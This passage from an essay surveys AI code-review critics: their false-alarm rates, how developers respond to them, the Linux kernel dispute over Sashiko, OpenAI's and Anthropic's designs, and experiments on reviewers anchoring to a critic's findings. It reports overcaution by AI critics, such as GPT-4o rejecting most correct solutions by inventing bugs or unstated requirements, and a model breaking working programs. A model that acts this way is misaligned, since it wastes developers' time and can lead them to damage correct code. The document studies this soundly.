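F is the hardest to estimate because false alarms add up, and one today can lead the team to miss a real bug later. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, pm215 (2026) recalls an old paper by the developers of Coverity, a static analyser, on why false alarms have to be rare. If there are too many, people decide the tool isn't worth their attention and also ignore the real problems it reports.

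### Critics that reject correct code

Some critics find fault with nearly everything. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of over 700 small programming tasks. Five models judged whether each solution met the written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and, if the verdict was no, corrected code.

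GPT-4o became much stricter as the prompts grew. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it wrongly rejected 184 correct solutions (35.9%) with the plain prompt and 451 (87.9%) with the fullest. The number of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 19 to about zero. The fullest prompt therefore led to about 14 more false rejections for each additional buggy solution it caught. By the reporting rule, that tradeoff could still be good for software in a pacemaker, but it would be terrible for most programs.

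This tendency, which Jin and Chen call overcorrection, varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already strict on the same tasks, and its false rejections rose only from 58.5% to 62.3%. On one set of tasks, asking Mistral's model for an explanation made it reject fewer correct solutions and accept more buggy ones. A more detailed prompt doesn't reliably make a critic more accurate, so a team that starts asking its critic for explanations or fixes should measure false alarms again.

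When the models rejected correct code, they seldom cited style or speed. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1% it relied on an unstated requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a boundary error, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. A filter for trivial comments would let nearly all of these through, because they describe serious bugs that don't exist. Jin and Chen recommend making the critic cite the exact requirement that the code violates and give an input that shows the failure. A reviewer could check both quickly, which would also lower c.

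Even when a model was right to reject code, its explanation could be misleading. The explanations correctly described the symptom, such as a wrong output, in over 90% of cases, but identified the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o judged whether the explanations were correct. They suggest that a reviewer who checks the stated cause and sees nothing wrong there shouldn't immediately dismiss the finding.

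Jin and Chen also tried to remove false rejections by running the critic's proposed fix. Their filter tests both the original program and the fixed one, and has a rule for each outcome:

- If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an acceptance.
- If the original passes and the fixed version fails, the critic has broken working code, and the filter also accepts the original.
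- If the original fails and the fixed version passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the critic gets up to two more attempts, after which its rejection stands unless they have settled the matter.

The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though in some cases the models accepted slightly more buggy programs. The filter ran the benchmark's own tests, which correct solutions should pass by design, as well as extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. A team reviewing a new pull request has no equivalent of the benchmark's tests, so the gain would probably be smaller there.

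The models in this study are older, and the programs are short. The Claude 5.5 models, which were told to fail a patch only on limited grounds, rejected correct Django patches far less often. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the better models or the narrower instructions reduced the false alarms, but they show that a critic can reject correct code at a much lower rate than GPT-4o did.

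### What developers do with the findings

In real projects nobody has a list of the true defects, so researchers look at how developers respond to critics' comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI critics that developers had added to their GitHub projects. They used language models to judge whether later code changes addressed each of 4,486 English-language comments that four critics had made on merged pull requests.

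Depending on the critic, 0.9% to 19.2% of the comments led to a change, compared with 60% of comments by people in the same projects. The two critics that commented on particular blocks of changed lines did better (6.5% and 19.2%) than the two that commented on whole files (0.9% and 4.2%). About 40% of the most widely used critic's comments contained nothing to act on, such as summaries of the code or general advice to test it thoroughly.

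Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were concise, included a snippet of code, or came from a critic that a developer had to start by hand. The last result may reflect the developers more than the critics, since someone who asks for a review is probably readier to act on it. The researchers chose these tools in January 2025, and many ran on models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current critics. The advice to be brief, point to the exact lines and show the code is probably less dated.

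*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* has newer data and more detail on why developers reject findings. It covers CodeRabbit's comments from September 2023 to September 2025, and sorts developers' replies to them into acceptances (36.4%), rejections (56.3%) and cases where the developer asked a colleague (7.3%). The reasons for the 17,500 rejections were:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% |
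| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| Outside the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In one of the false alarms, CodeRabbit flagged a risk that a page would go on loading more results forever. The developer answered that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. CodeRabbit evidently lacked information about how the server behaved. In another case, CodeRabbit flagged missing error handling in a new function, and the developer rejected the finding, replying that the code was a prototype and left out error handling on purpose. The finding was correct, but acting on it would have prevented almost no harm.

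False alarms made up about 24% of the replies, which would be a fairly good record if it held for the comments that got no reply. But developers replied to only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments, about 9%. The study doesn't count developers who silently fixed a problem or silently ignored a false alarm, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The labels also lean towards rejection, because GPT-5.1 assigned most of them under instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly showed acceptance or called in another person.

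Developers rejected comments about function and maintainability at the same rate, about 56%, but for different reasons. More than a third of the functional comments were invalid, compared with a quarter of those about maintainability, where the developer more often just disagreed. Over the two years, the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the share of rejections due to invalid findings fell while the share due to disagreement grew. Better models seem to be reducing the false alarms, but even a more capable model can't take into account that a file is a prototype unless its input includes that information.

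The researchers also trained small models to predict, from the comment and the code, whether a developer would reject a finding. The best reached an F1 score of 76%. A team could use such a model to hold back findings before anyone sees them, but if developers regularly dismiss a kind of warning that is correct, the model will learn to hide it.

A finding can be correct even if it leads to no code change. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of replies to AI agents' review comments, describes developers who accept that a suggestion is valid but consider it unnecessary or postpone it to a later pull request. Others sarcastically dismiss comments as worthless. Counting only code changes would group postponed bugs with comments dismissed as worthless.

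### The dispute among Linux kernel developers

In spring 2026, Linux kernel developers argued openly about how many false alarms to tolerate from Sashiko, an AI critic that had begun reviewing the patches they email to each other. LWN covered the argument in *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko's review a required step. Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory-management developer, objected that it was too noisy for maintainers who were already overworked.

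Morton backed his position with a count, which Stoakes (2026) quotes in an email to the developers' mailing list. Morton searched for his emails that mentioned Sashiko. In 22 cases the patch's author replied that it needed changes, and in 2 that it needed none. One reply was unclear, a few said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Of the clear replies, 92% confirmed a problem. If the unanswered emails counted as misses, the share would be about 55%.

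According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Stoakes's answer to Morton's roughly 60% hit rate was that it counted reviews, not comments. If a review has five comments and one of them is right, the review is a hit, but the author still has to check four false alarms. The same post found 466 findings in 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. At that length, a 60% hit rate per review could mean that only about a quarter of the findings are real, if each successful review contains just one. It could also mean about 60%, if all the findings in a review tend to be right or wrong together. (This is arithmetic from two different sets of reviews, so it is only a rough range.)

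The developers' own estimates fall within that range. One developer who tried Sashiko early replied to its announcement that the output was "maybe 50/50 noise/signal", but also called the tool very useful and said it had fixed a bunch of bugs. When Morton proposed holding back patches that Sashiko could not review, Stoakes cited the same 50% and suggested waiting until the share of signal was above 90%. Gushchin (2026) quotes this passage in his answer. Sashiko's makers were more optimistic. The online item *Sashiko* quotes them as putting false alarms "well within 20 percent range", based on limited manual checks, with most of the false alarms in a grey zone.

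Accurate findings can also be a burden. The blog post sorted the findings by their wording and classed 9% as describing problems already present in the surrounding code. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up more than a quarter of the text on average. An author who changed a few lines could therefore learn about somebody else's bug and might feel obliged to answer for it. The post didn't check whether any of the findings were correct.

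Readers of the LWN article argued about whether a false alarm from a critic is worse than one from a person. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, wrote that most developers he had talked to found the critic's false alarm rate acceptable, and that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions". pm215 replied that a person learns something about the code when a mistaken question is answered, whereas a critic's mistake is "pure loss". This is a good objection if the critic doesn't retain the answer, but CodeRabbit stores developers' corrections for later reviews, which should recover some of the loss.

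Commenting on the same article, iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, suggested that a false alarm could do more than waste time, since a convincing one could lead a developer to add bugs to correct code. Another reader, Paf, thought this concern was overblown because, in his experience, Sashiko was hardly ever wrong when it stated firmly that something was a bug, and its weaker comments were clearly worded as uncertain. That is one person's impression, and Xiang and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 break 13 working programs when its changes went straight into Claude's code, so the danger is real at least when no person checks the changes first.

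In May 2026 the kernel's developers still disagreed about Sashiko's false alarms. The maintainers of ext4, a widely used file system, first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. After this trial they were satisfied that false alarms were rare enough, according to an email to the kernel mailing list. In the same month, Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* that Sashiko had issued a formal reviewer's statement. He wrote that its output contained so many false alarms and misleading comments that he couldn't consider it a review at all.

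Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same precision. If half the findings are real, the simple rule favours reporting any finding whose bug, if real, would outweigh the effort of two checks. Many kernel bugs must pass that test easily, given how many computers run Linux. But missed bugs mainly harm users, while a small group of authors and maintainers does all the checking. If they have no spare hours, even a check that is worthwhile in principle will displace other work that may matter more.

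### OpenAI's preference for precision

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that people bypass safeguards that are slow or noisy, so a critic that finds more bugs in a test may catch fewer in use. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. They first trained the critic to be precise, then tried to raise recall without losing precision.

The critic comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Inside OpenAI, authors change the code in response to 52.7% of all its comments. These rates are far higher than those Sun and colleagues found for the older critics, though the developers, projects and counting methods all differ.

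The reasons developers gave for rejecting CodeRabbit's findings also explain why a response rate of about half doesn't mean that half the comments were false alarms. The rate could also overstate how many comments were right, because authors often have Codex make the change, which takes so little effort that they may accept a doubtful suggestion instead of investigating it. Separating these possibilities would require an outside test with known defects.

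Trębacz and colleagues take the similar response rates on AI-written and human-written code as a sign that the critic still works on code from its own underlying model. But a response rate covers only the problems the critic reported. If Codex began to write bugs that the critic couldn't detect, the comments could stay just as useful while the critic missed more bugs. Those bugs would be in the 64% of Codex-written pull requests that received no comments, and a policy of staying silent when in doubt makes that group larger. OpenAI warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee, and reports, without figures, that fewer merged pull requests now need a bug fix afterwards.

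### Anthropic's separate check of each finding

Anthropic's Code Review tries to keep recall high by separating search from verification. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other checks then try to rule out false alarms, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. The search agents can be over-sensitive because the later checks can remove doubtful findings.

Suppose the search produces 20 candidate bugs, of which 8 are real. If the check keeps 7 of the real ones and 3 of the 12 false ones, precision rises from 40% to 70%, but one real bug is lost. The check can't add bugs that the search missed. It may also share the searchers' gaps in knowledge, so it will probably remove careless misreadings more reliably than mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that some library function doesn't exist.

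Ranking findings by severity reduces the time reviewers spend on false alarms, though it doesn't remove them. A reviewer can start with the most severe finding and stop when the next one no longer seems worth the time. The reviewer is then applying the reporting rule by hand, often with a better idea than the critic of how much harm a bug would do.

Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share of its pull requests with substantive review comments also rose to 54%. Together, these figures suggest that the critic reports many problems and is almost never wrong, which would be far better than any other result in this section.

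However, a finding that isn't marked incorrect may still be wrong, because an engineer who disagrees with it can ignore it and merge. If Anthropic's engineers marked false alarms only as often as developers replied to CodeRabbit, about 9% of the time, then a critic with 1% of its findings marked incorrect would be wrong in about 11% of them. Nobody outside the company knows how often its engineers mark false alarms. They may do so more often than 9% of the time, since they are testing their own product.

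An engineer who believes a false alarm won't mark it as wrong, and may change correct code because of it. Nitpicks aren't counted either, because they are true. To measure the critic's precision, Anthropic would need someone to check every finding in a random sample, including those that got no response.

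## Whether people approve better with a critic's help

Precision and recall describe a critic's findings, but the critic helps only if reviewers approve less faulty work with it than they would alone. A reviewer can dismiss a correct finding, act on a false alarm, or check only the listed problems and stop looking. Researchers test whether critiques help by giving them to some reviewers and not others, then comparing the problems each group finds. In the experiments so far, people with a critique reported more problems, but it is less clear that they caught more of the important ones.

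### Raters who start from a critique

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked raters to find flaws in short summaries, each written to answer a question about a passage. Some summaries were written by a model, some by people, and some by people deliberately trying to mislead, so for the misleading ones the researchers knew in advance which flaw raters should find. Raters who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in all three kinds of summary. They also found the intended flaw in the misleading summaries 50% more often. The second result is better evidence that critiques help, because raters can raise a flaw count by adding trivial flaws.

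Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came from the model. The number of model critiques they used was about equal to the number of flaws unassisted raters found. So if an unassisted rater finds 10 flaws, an assisted one reports about 15, roughly 10 from the model and 5 of her own. If she had searched as hard as the unassisted rater and found only flaws the model missed, she would have reported 20. Either the model had already listed half the flaws she would have found, or having the list made her search less, and the counts fit both explanations.

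Summaries are also easy to check. A rater who reads that a summary leaves out the video game can look at the passage, which was usually no more than about three pages long. Saunders and colleagues assume that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, and they give code as an example, because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. That is true of the faulty `startswith` check, which a single test can confirm, but less true of CodeRabbit's warning that a page would keep loading results forever, which the developer could dismiss only because he knew how the server behaved.

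McAleese and colleagues ran a similar comparison on code. Contractors critiqued ChatGPT's answers, either from scratch or starting from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. On bugs that raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT data, the critiques that started from CriticGPT's comments were substantially more comprehensive than those written from scratch, meaning they left out fewer clear and severe problems. But they were no more comprehensive than the critiques CriticGPT wrote alone.

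The contractors helped mostly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes. Critiques by people alone had the fewest false alarms and nitpicks, CriticGPT's had the most, and the combined critiques fell in between. This fits how the contractors used the form. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom reworded them or added their own. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the combined critiques made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did alone at any setting of its search.

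Contractors with CriticGPT's help still let through more false alarms and nitpicks than contractors without it, so some of the critic's mistakes ended up in reviews a person had approved. These contractors probably spent far longer on each answer than reviewers spend on most pull requests, and a hurried reviewer might delete fewer of the bad comments.

The result on "flawless" answers comes closest to testing approval, because a rater had already approved all of them. Contractors substantially downgraded 24% of the answers that the critic had flagged, compared with 6% of the flawless answers that a second rater reviewed without a critique. At these rates, a second rater who reads 1,000 flawless answers unaided will downgrade about 60. If the critic flags 250 of the 1,000, raters will also downgrade about 60, after reading a quarter as many answers. If it flags more, they will downgrade more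 than the unaided rater.

That would save labour, but the experiment doesn't show how much the wording of the critique helped. Raters might have downgraded many of the flagged answers if asked to look again with no explanation. Nobody established that the downgrades were right, either, so the 24% would include any cases where a false alarm persuaded the rater. Still, in the other 76% of cases the raters saw the critic's complaint and didn't think it mattered much, so they weren't just following the critic.

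### Developers who start from a ChatGPT review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the same kind of help on 29 professional developers and got a much less encouraging result. The developers had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. They reviewed small Python or Java programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 defects across the 12 versions of the programs, avoiding obvious ones such as a bug that crashes the program. Most of the defects were maintainability problems, like duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the code, and the rest were functional bugs.

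Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In the first condition, the developer had no help. In the second, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for "a detailed code review", and its comments were already in the developer's editor, where the developer could delete, edit or add to them. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that listed exactly the planted defects, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developer that it came from an AI tool. This imitates a critic with perfect recall and no false alarms. The analysis used 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

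| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted defects found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

*Averages from Tufano and colleagues, except the shares of planted defects, which are medians.*

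Developers with ChatGPT's review reported about four more problems each, but found no more of the planted defects. To see whether the extra problems mattered, Tufano and colleagues asked two other developers to rate severity from 1 (need not delay approval) to 3 (must delay approval). The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other problems that unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra ones averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only loosely, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little, but the planted defects were clearly more serious than the rest. ChatGPT missed some of the most serious planted defects, including a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

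The help didn't save time. Developers given either kind of review took about 15 minutes longer on average, though the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty. The code's author also has more to read. Final reviews that began from ChatGPT's comments ran to about 28 sentences, compared with 16 for reviews written from scratch, but covered a similar number of lines of code.

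The perfect review shows that a better critic wouldn't necessarily make reviewing faster. The developers kept every correct comment, but they couldn't know the list was perfect, so they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A critic can save that time only if people trust it enough to skip the check, and skipping it is safe only if the critic is reliable.

### Whether the list narrows the search

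ChatGPT's reviews alone covered 42% of the planted defects on average, and the developers who started from them covered 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied review biased these developers, who found very few planted defects that it hadn't mentioned. This tendency to stay close to the first information one receives is usually called anchoring.

The shortfall could also come from overlap between the defects that ChatGPT and the developers find. If ChatGPT found only defects that the developers would have found anyway, the two together would reach 50% however hard the developers searched. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have reached about 71%. The overlap is probably somewhere between these two cases, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. The results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from anchoring and how much from overlap.

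The number of problems that developers added by themselves suggests that they didn't search much less. Each program had four planted defects on average, so an unassisted developer who found half of them also reported about 5.7 other problems. Developers with the perfect review kept its 4 comments and added about 5.6 problems of their own. They had the planted defects handed to them and still went on to find as many other things as people who had received nothing. With ChatGPT's review, developers added about 4.7 problems. That is fewer, but ChatGPT had already listed some of the problems they would otherwise have written down. (These figures mix averages and medians, so they are approximate.)

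The effect on where people looked is clearer. Unassisted developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 407 for those given the perfect review and 371 for those given ChatGPT's, even though the reviews written with ChatGPT's help listed the most problems. In the Java number converter, three unassisted developers made eight comments in places where neither of the others had commented, while three developers with ChatGPT's review made only three. There was no clear difference in how many lines a single review covered, but people who started from the same list wrote more similar reviews.

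This does little harm if only one person reviews a change. If a team relies on two reviewers because each catches things the other misses, giving both the same list removes part of the reason for having two. In RLHF, the harm could be greater. When raters make different mistakes, some cancel out in the data, but raters who all read the same critic may make the same ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

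The experiments found similar increases in the number of problems people reported with a critic's help. Developers with ChatGPT's review reported 53% more problems than those without it, and raters of summaries found about 50% more flaws with a critique. The results differed for defects that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Raters with a critique found more of the intended flaws in misleading summaries, but developers with ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted defects than those without it.

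The quality of the critic probably explains a good part of this. A critic's list can raise a person's recall only if it includes defects the person would have missed. GPT-4, given a one-sentence request, found 42% of the planted defects, fewer than the developers found unaided. CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained for the job, caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. Developers given the perfect review, a complete list of the defects, reported nearly everything on it, which also suggests that the critic's quality matters. A present-day critic that can read a whole repository and run code would presumably find more than 42%, though it might not reach 100%.

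The participants also differed. OpenAI's contractors sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, which a critic can supply. Any experienced programmer could understand the programs in the developers' experiment, so a critic had less to add.

The experiments also measured different things. CriticGPT's contractors judged how comprehensive a critique was by comparing it with others, and they had a description of the known bug. Tufano and colleagues counted planted defects one by one, and most of those were maintainability problems, which CriticGPT's contractors were not especially looking for. A critic could easily help people find crashes and wrong answers but do little to help them find duplicated code.

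The developers' experiment may also have been too small to detect a useful gain, as its researchers admit. They estimated that ChatGPT's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted defect, with a standard error of 0.351 on a logarithmic scale. By the usual calculation, the true effect could be anything from halving the odds to doubling them. A developer who finds 50% of the defects alone might therefore find as few as 33% with help, or as many as 66%. A very large benefit from that critic is unlikely, but a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

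None of these studies measured actual approval decisions. The developers submitted comments and a confidence score but didn't decide whether to merge. Finding more defects doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, because a reviewer can find a defect and approve the change anyway, or hold up good code over a convincing false alarm.

### Over-reliance

A person relies too much on a critic if she accepts its findings without checking them enough, or treats the lack of other findings as evidence that the rest of the work is fine.

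The evidence is mixed on how well people judge which of a critic's findings to accept. OpenAI's contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's comments but kept some false ones. The professional developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments on average. Tufano and colleagues infer that the developers thought the comments valid, but nobody counted the false alarms, so it's hard to say whether the 89% reflects good comments or lax checking. People do have a reason to be lax with small findings, because keeping a comment that suggests an extra explanation in the code is quicker than arguing with it.

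When a critic reports no defects, its effect on the reviewer is harder to study, because a person who stops looking leaves no trace. OpenAI warns that a clean review doesn't guarantee that the work is free of defects. In the developers' experiment, neither kind of supplied review had a statistically significant effect on confidence. That's mildly reassuring, but it also means that developers who were given every planted defect were scarcely surer of their reviews than developers who had missed half of them. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers become confident by understanding the program, and that a list of problems doesn't help them understand it.

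Experiments this short can't show much about habit. Some of the developers may never have used an automated reviewer before, so they hadn't had time to learn when to trust one. After six months with a critic, reviewers may check less if it has been right, or ignore it if it has raised false alarms. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved more pull requests without comment as AI reviews spread. But their workload had also doubled, so it's unclear whether they were trusting the AI reviews or running out of time.

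### Before or after the reviewer's own reading

If a list of findings draws reviewers toward the places it mentions, it might be better to show it after they have looked for themselves. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order. They don't expect it to save time but think it could turn up problems the reviewer missed. It would also keep reviewers' searches independent of the critic and of each other.

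They didn't test the recommendation, and the gain would depend on how many defects both the developer and ChatGPT miss. With their figures of 50% for developers and 42% for ChatGPT, the combined share of defects found could be anywhere from 50%, if ChatGPT finds nothing that the developer would miss, to 92%, if the two find entirely different defects. If their misses were unrelated, it would be about 71%. The recommendation also requires the reviewer to go over the code twice, and she may be reluctant to reopen a review that she considers finished.

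Earlier experiments that they summarise suggest that early information isn't always harmful. In one, with 85 participants, existing review comments helped people find particular kinds of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked. In another, with 106 participants, people were more likely to find a bug when the file containing it appeared earlier. Since attention runs out, a critic that directs people to the riskiest file first could help a lot, even if it gave no other feedback, but it would do harm if it picked the wrong file.

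Another option is to give the findings to the author instead of the reviewer, so that the author can fix the problems before anyone else reads the change. The reviewer then gets better code and has no list of findings to anchor on. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar suggested something like this when they tried out an AI assistant. However, a reviewer who knows that a critic has already checked the code may read it less carefully. Tufano and colleagues leave the effect of early automated reviews on code authors to later research.

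### Shown, collapsed or on request

A person who sees AI output next to the code may feel obliged to check it. Meta found this in two randomised trials, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025). The trials tested a tool that used GPT-4o to write patches carrying out human reviewers' comments. The tool wasn't a critic, but it raises the same question of how extra AI output affects a reviewer.

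In the trial from October to November 2024, both the author and the reviewer could see the patches. Compared with a control group that got no patches, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for the looking time as well, but its results table has 6.7%.) Reviews took longer when more patches were on display, even if the reviewer didn't accept or reject any. Reviewers told Meta that after asking the author to fix something, they felt they had to vet the patches for it before they could accept the change.

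Meta then collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, where reviewers could still open them, while authors continued to see them in full. In a second trial, from late November to December, the differences from the control group shrank to 0.4% for time in review and 1.2% for looking time, and neither was statistically significant. Authors applied patches for about 10.5% of the comments that called for a change, the same rate as before.

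Meta's trials included tens of thousands of engineers, enough to detect a slowdown of about 5%, while the experiment on 29 developers was too small to confirm one of about a third. But Maddila and colleagues measured time, not defects, so the reviewers who spent longer may also have caught faulty patches. Collapsing a critic's findings is also riskier than collapsing a patch, because the patch only addressed something the reviewer had already noticed, while a finding may describe a problem she hasn't noticed and may miss if she never opens it. A team could reasonably collapse the minor findings and leave the severe ones open, although Meta's trials didn't test that.

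An alternative to showing or collapsing findings is to wait until the reviewer asks. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues compared this with an upfront review at WirelessCar, where ten people, mostly software engineers, each reviewed two real pull requests from the company. The assistant began one review with a summary of the change and its possible problems, and in the other it waited for a question. The researchers alternated which pull request went with which version. They designed the second version partly out of concern that highlighted lines can cause reviewers to miss problems elsewhere.

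The participants generally preferred to get the AI's review upfront, especially for large pull requests or code they didn't know, though this also depended on how serious the change was. The effect of familiarity makes sense, because someone who has worked on a program for years can find her own way through a change, while a newcomer may not know what to ask. Participants valued the faster understanding and extra thoroughness, but complained of false alarms, a lack of trust and the clumsy interface.

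This is an exploratory study of what developers like. The researchers built the tool themselves, watched the sessions, sometimes suggested how to rephrase a question, and then interviewed the developers about it. They didn't measure how many defects anyone found, so the study can't settle whether the upfront review caused the narrowing that the silent version was supposed to avoid. Developers could well prefer an arrangement because it makes them feel thorough, even if another would make their reviews more thorough.

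### Reviewing code that people know is AI-written

In 2026 reviewers increasingly know or assume that AI wrote the code they review, which might make them more careful even without a critic. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations review four short Python files. Some passages carried a label saying that a chatbot had written them, along with the supposed prompt. People had actually written all of the code, and each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference came from the label and not from the code.

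People looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds, or 33%, on a six-line passage that usually took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference on very short, simple passages. But people's eyes jumped the same distance between resting points with or without the label. Short jumps suggest careful, line-by-line reading rather than skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it any more thoroughly.

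Many participants believed otherwise. In interviews afterwards, some said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but this didn't show up in their eye movements. Twenty of the 32 said they had treated all the code alike, yet they too tended to give the labelled passages extra attention. Reviewers' reports of their own care are evidently a poor guide to what they do, which is another reason for caution about the preferences at WirelessCar.

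The extra time might help. An earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. But they may have looked longer because they had already noticed something wrong. Khojah and colleagues put faults and maintainability problems into all four files to make the task realistic, but they told participants they wouldn't be scored and didn't count how many problems anyone found.

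Participants who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code. Those who trusted it less checked the logic, in some cases because they thought AI-written code could pass the tests and still be wrong. One test manager said he expected more logical errors from people than from AI. He would presumably miss the subtle functional bugs that critics look for, so a critic might help him more than it would help a suspicious colleague.

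Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Half of them treated it at least partly as a statement of requirements, and some of these looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. A human reviewer can't make this comparison without a specification, and Zietsman argues that a critic can't either. Keeping the original request attached to an AI-written pull request takes almost no effort and gives both the reviewer and the critic something to check against, though an unclear request will still mislead them.

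When a person reviews an AI-written pull request in public on GitHub, a critic has now usually commented on it too. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same projects. A person visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in each group. Of those, a critic also commented on 81% of the AI-written ones and 46% of the human-written ones. The data don't show who commented first, but the experiments on anchoring apply directly to people who review code with a critic's comments on the same page.

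About 26% of the comments people leave on AI-written code give orders to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Excluding those comments and messages to other automated tools, people left about 43 comments for every 100 AI-written pull requests and 74 for every 100 human-written ones (rates calculated from the study's counts). The remaining comments still include remarks like "looks good to me" and "thanks", because the researchers couldn't reliably separate them from real criticism.

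This doesn't prove that people check AI-written code less. Duma and colleagues couldn't see approvals that left no comment, and they didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a bug may have found it through careful review, or may have passed on a critic's finding without reading the code. The pull request record looks the same in both cases.

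## Finding security flaws

A program with a security flaw can work correctly every day, because the flaw does harm only when somebody supplies input the author didn't expect. Hurried reviewers and ordinary tests easily miss such flaws, so a critic could help a lot. But serious flaws are rare in the changes a critic reads, so even a careful critic can raise many more false alarms than correct warnings.

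### A folder check that looks right

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 47 people, most of them students, wrote short programs with security risks. In the `/safedir` task, they had to write a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. Of the 33 people who had an AI assistant, 4 wrote a secure version, and so did 4 of the 14 who had none. The groups are too small for that gap to mean much by itself. The assistant's mistake is more informative. Its code often checked that the path began with `/safedir` without first working out where the path led. People who wrote an insecure function also trusted the assistant's security more than those who wrote a secure one did.

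McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT a better answer to the same task, written by ChatGPT. This answer converts the path to a full one with Python's `os.path.abspath`, which also resolves any `..` (an instruction to go up one folder), and opens the file only if the result starts with `/safedir`.

| Path requested | Text that the function checks | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | `/safedir/report.txt` | opens | yes |
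| `/home/ann/diary.txt` | `/home/ann/diary.txt` | refuses | yes |
| `/safedir/../home/ann/diary.txt` | `/home/ann/diary.txt` | refuses | yes |
| `/safedir_private/pay.txt` | `/safedir_private/pay.txt` | opens | no |
| `/safedir/notes`, a link to Ann's diary | `/safedir/notes` | opens | no |

*Illustrative paths, worked through the function's code.*

The function passes the first three rows, which are the ones a careful developer would probably test. It also reads almost exactly like the request, since a file inside `/safedir` has a path that starts with `/safedir`. But a path can start with `/safedir` without being inside that directory.

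The fourth row fails because the function compares text, not folders. The fifth involves a symbolic link, an entry in one folder that leads to a file somewhere else. `abspath` doesn't resolve the link because it only tidies the text of the path and never checks the disk. Both failures depend on something outside the function, so the code might be harmless for years until an administrator creates `/safedir_backup`.

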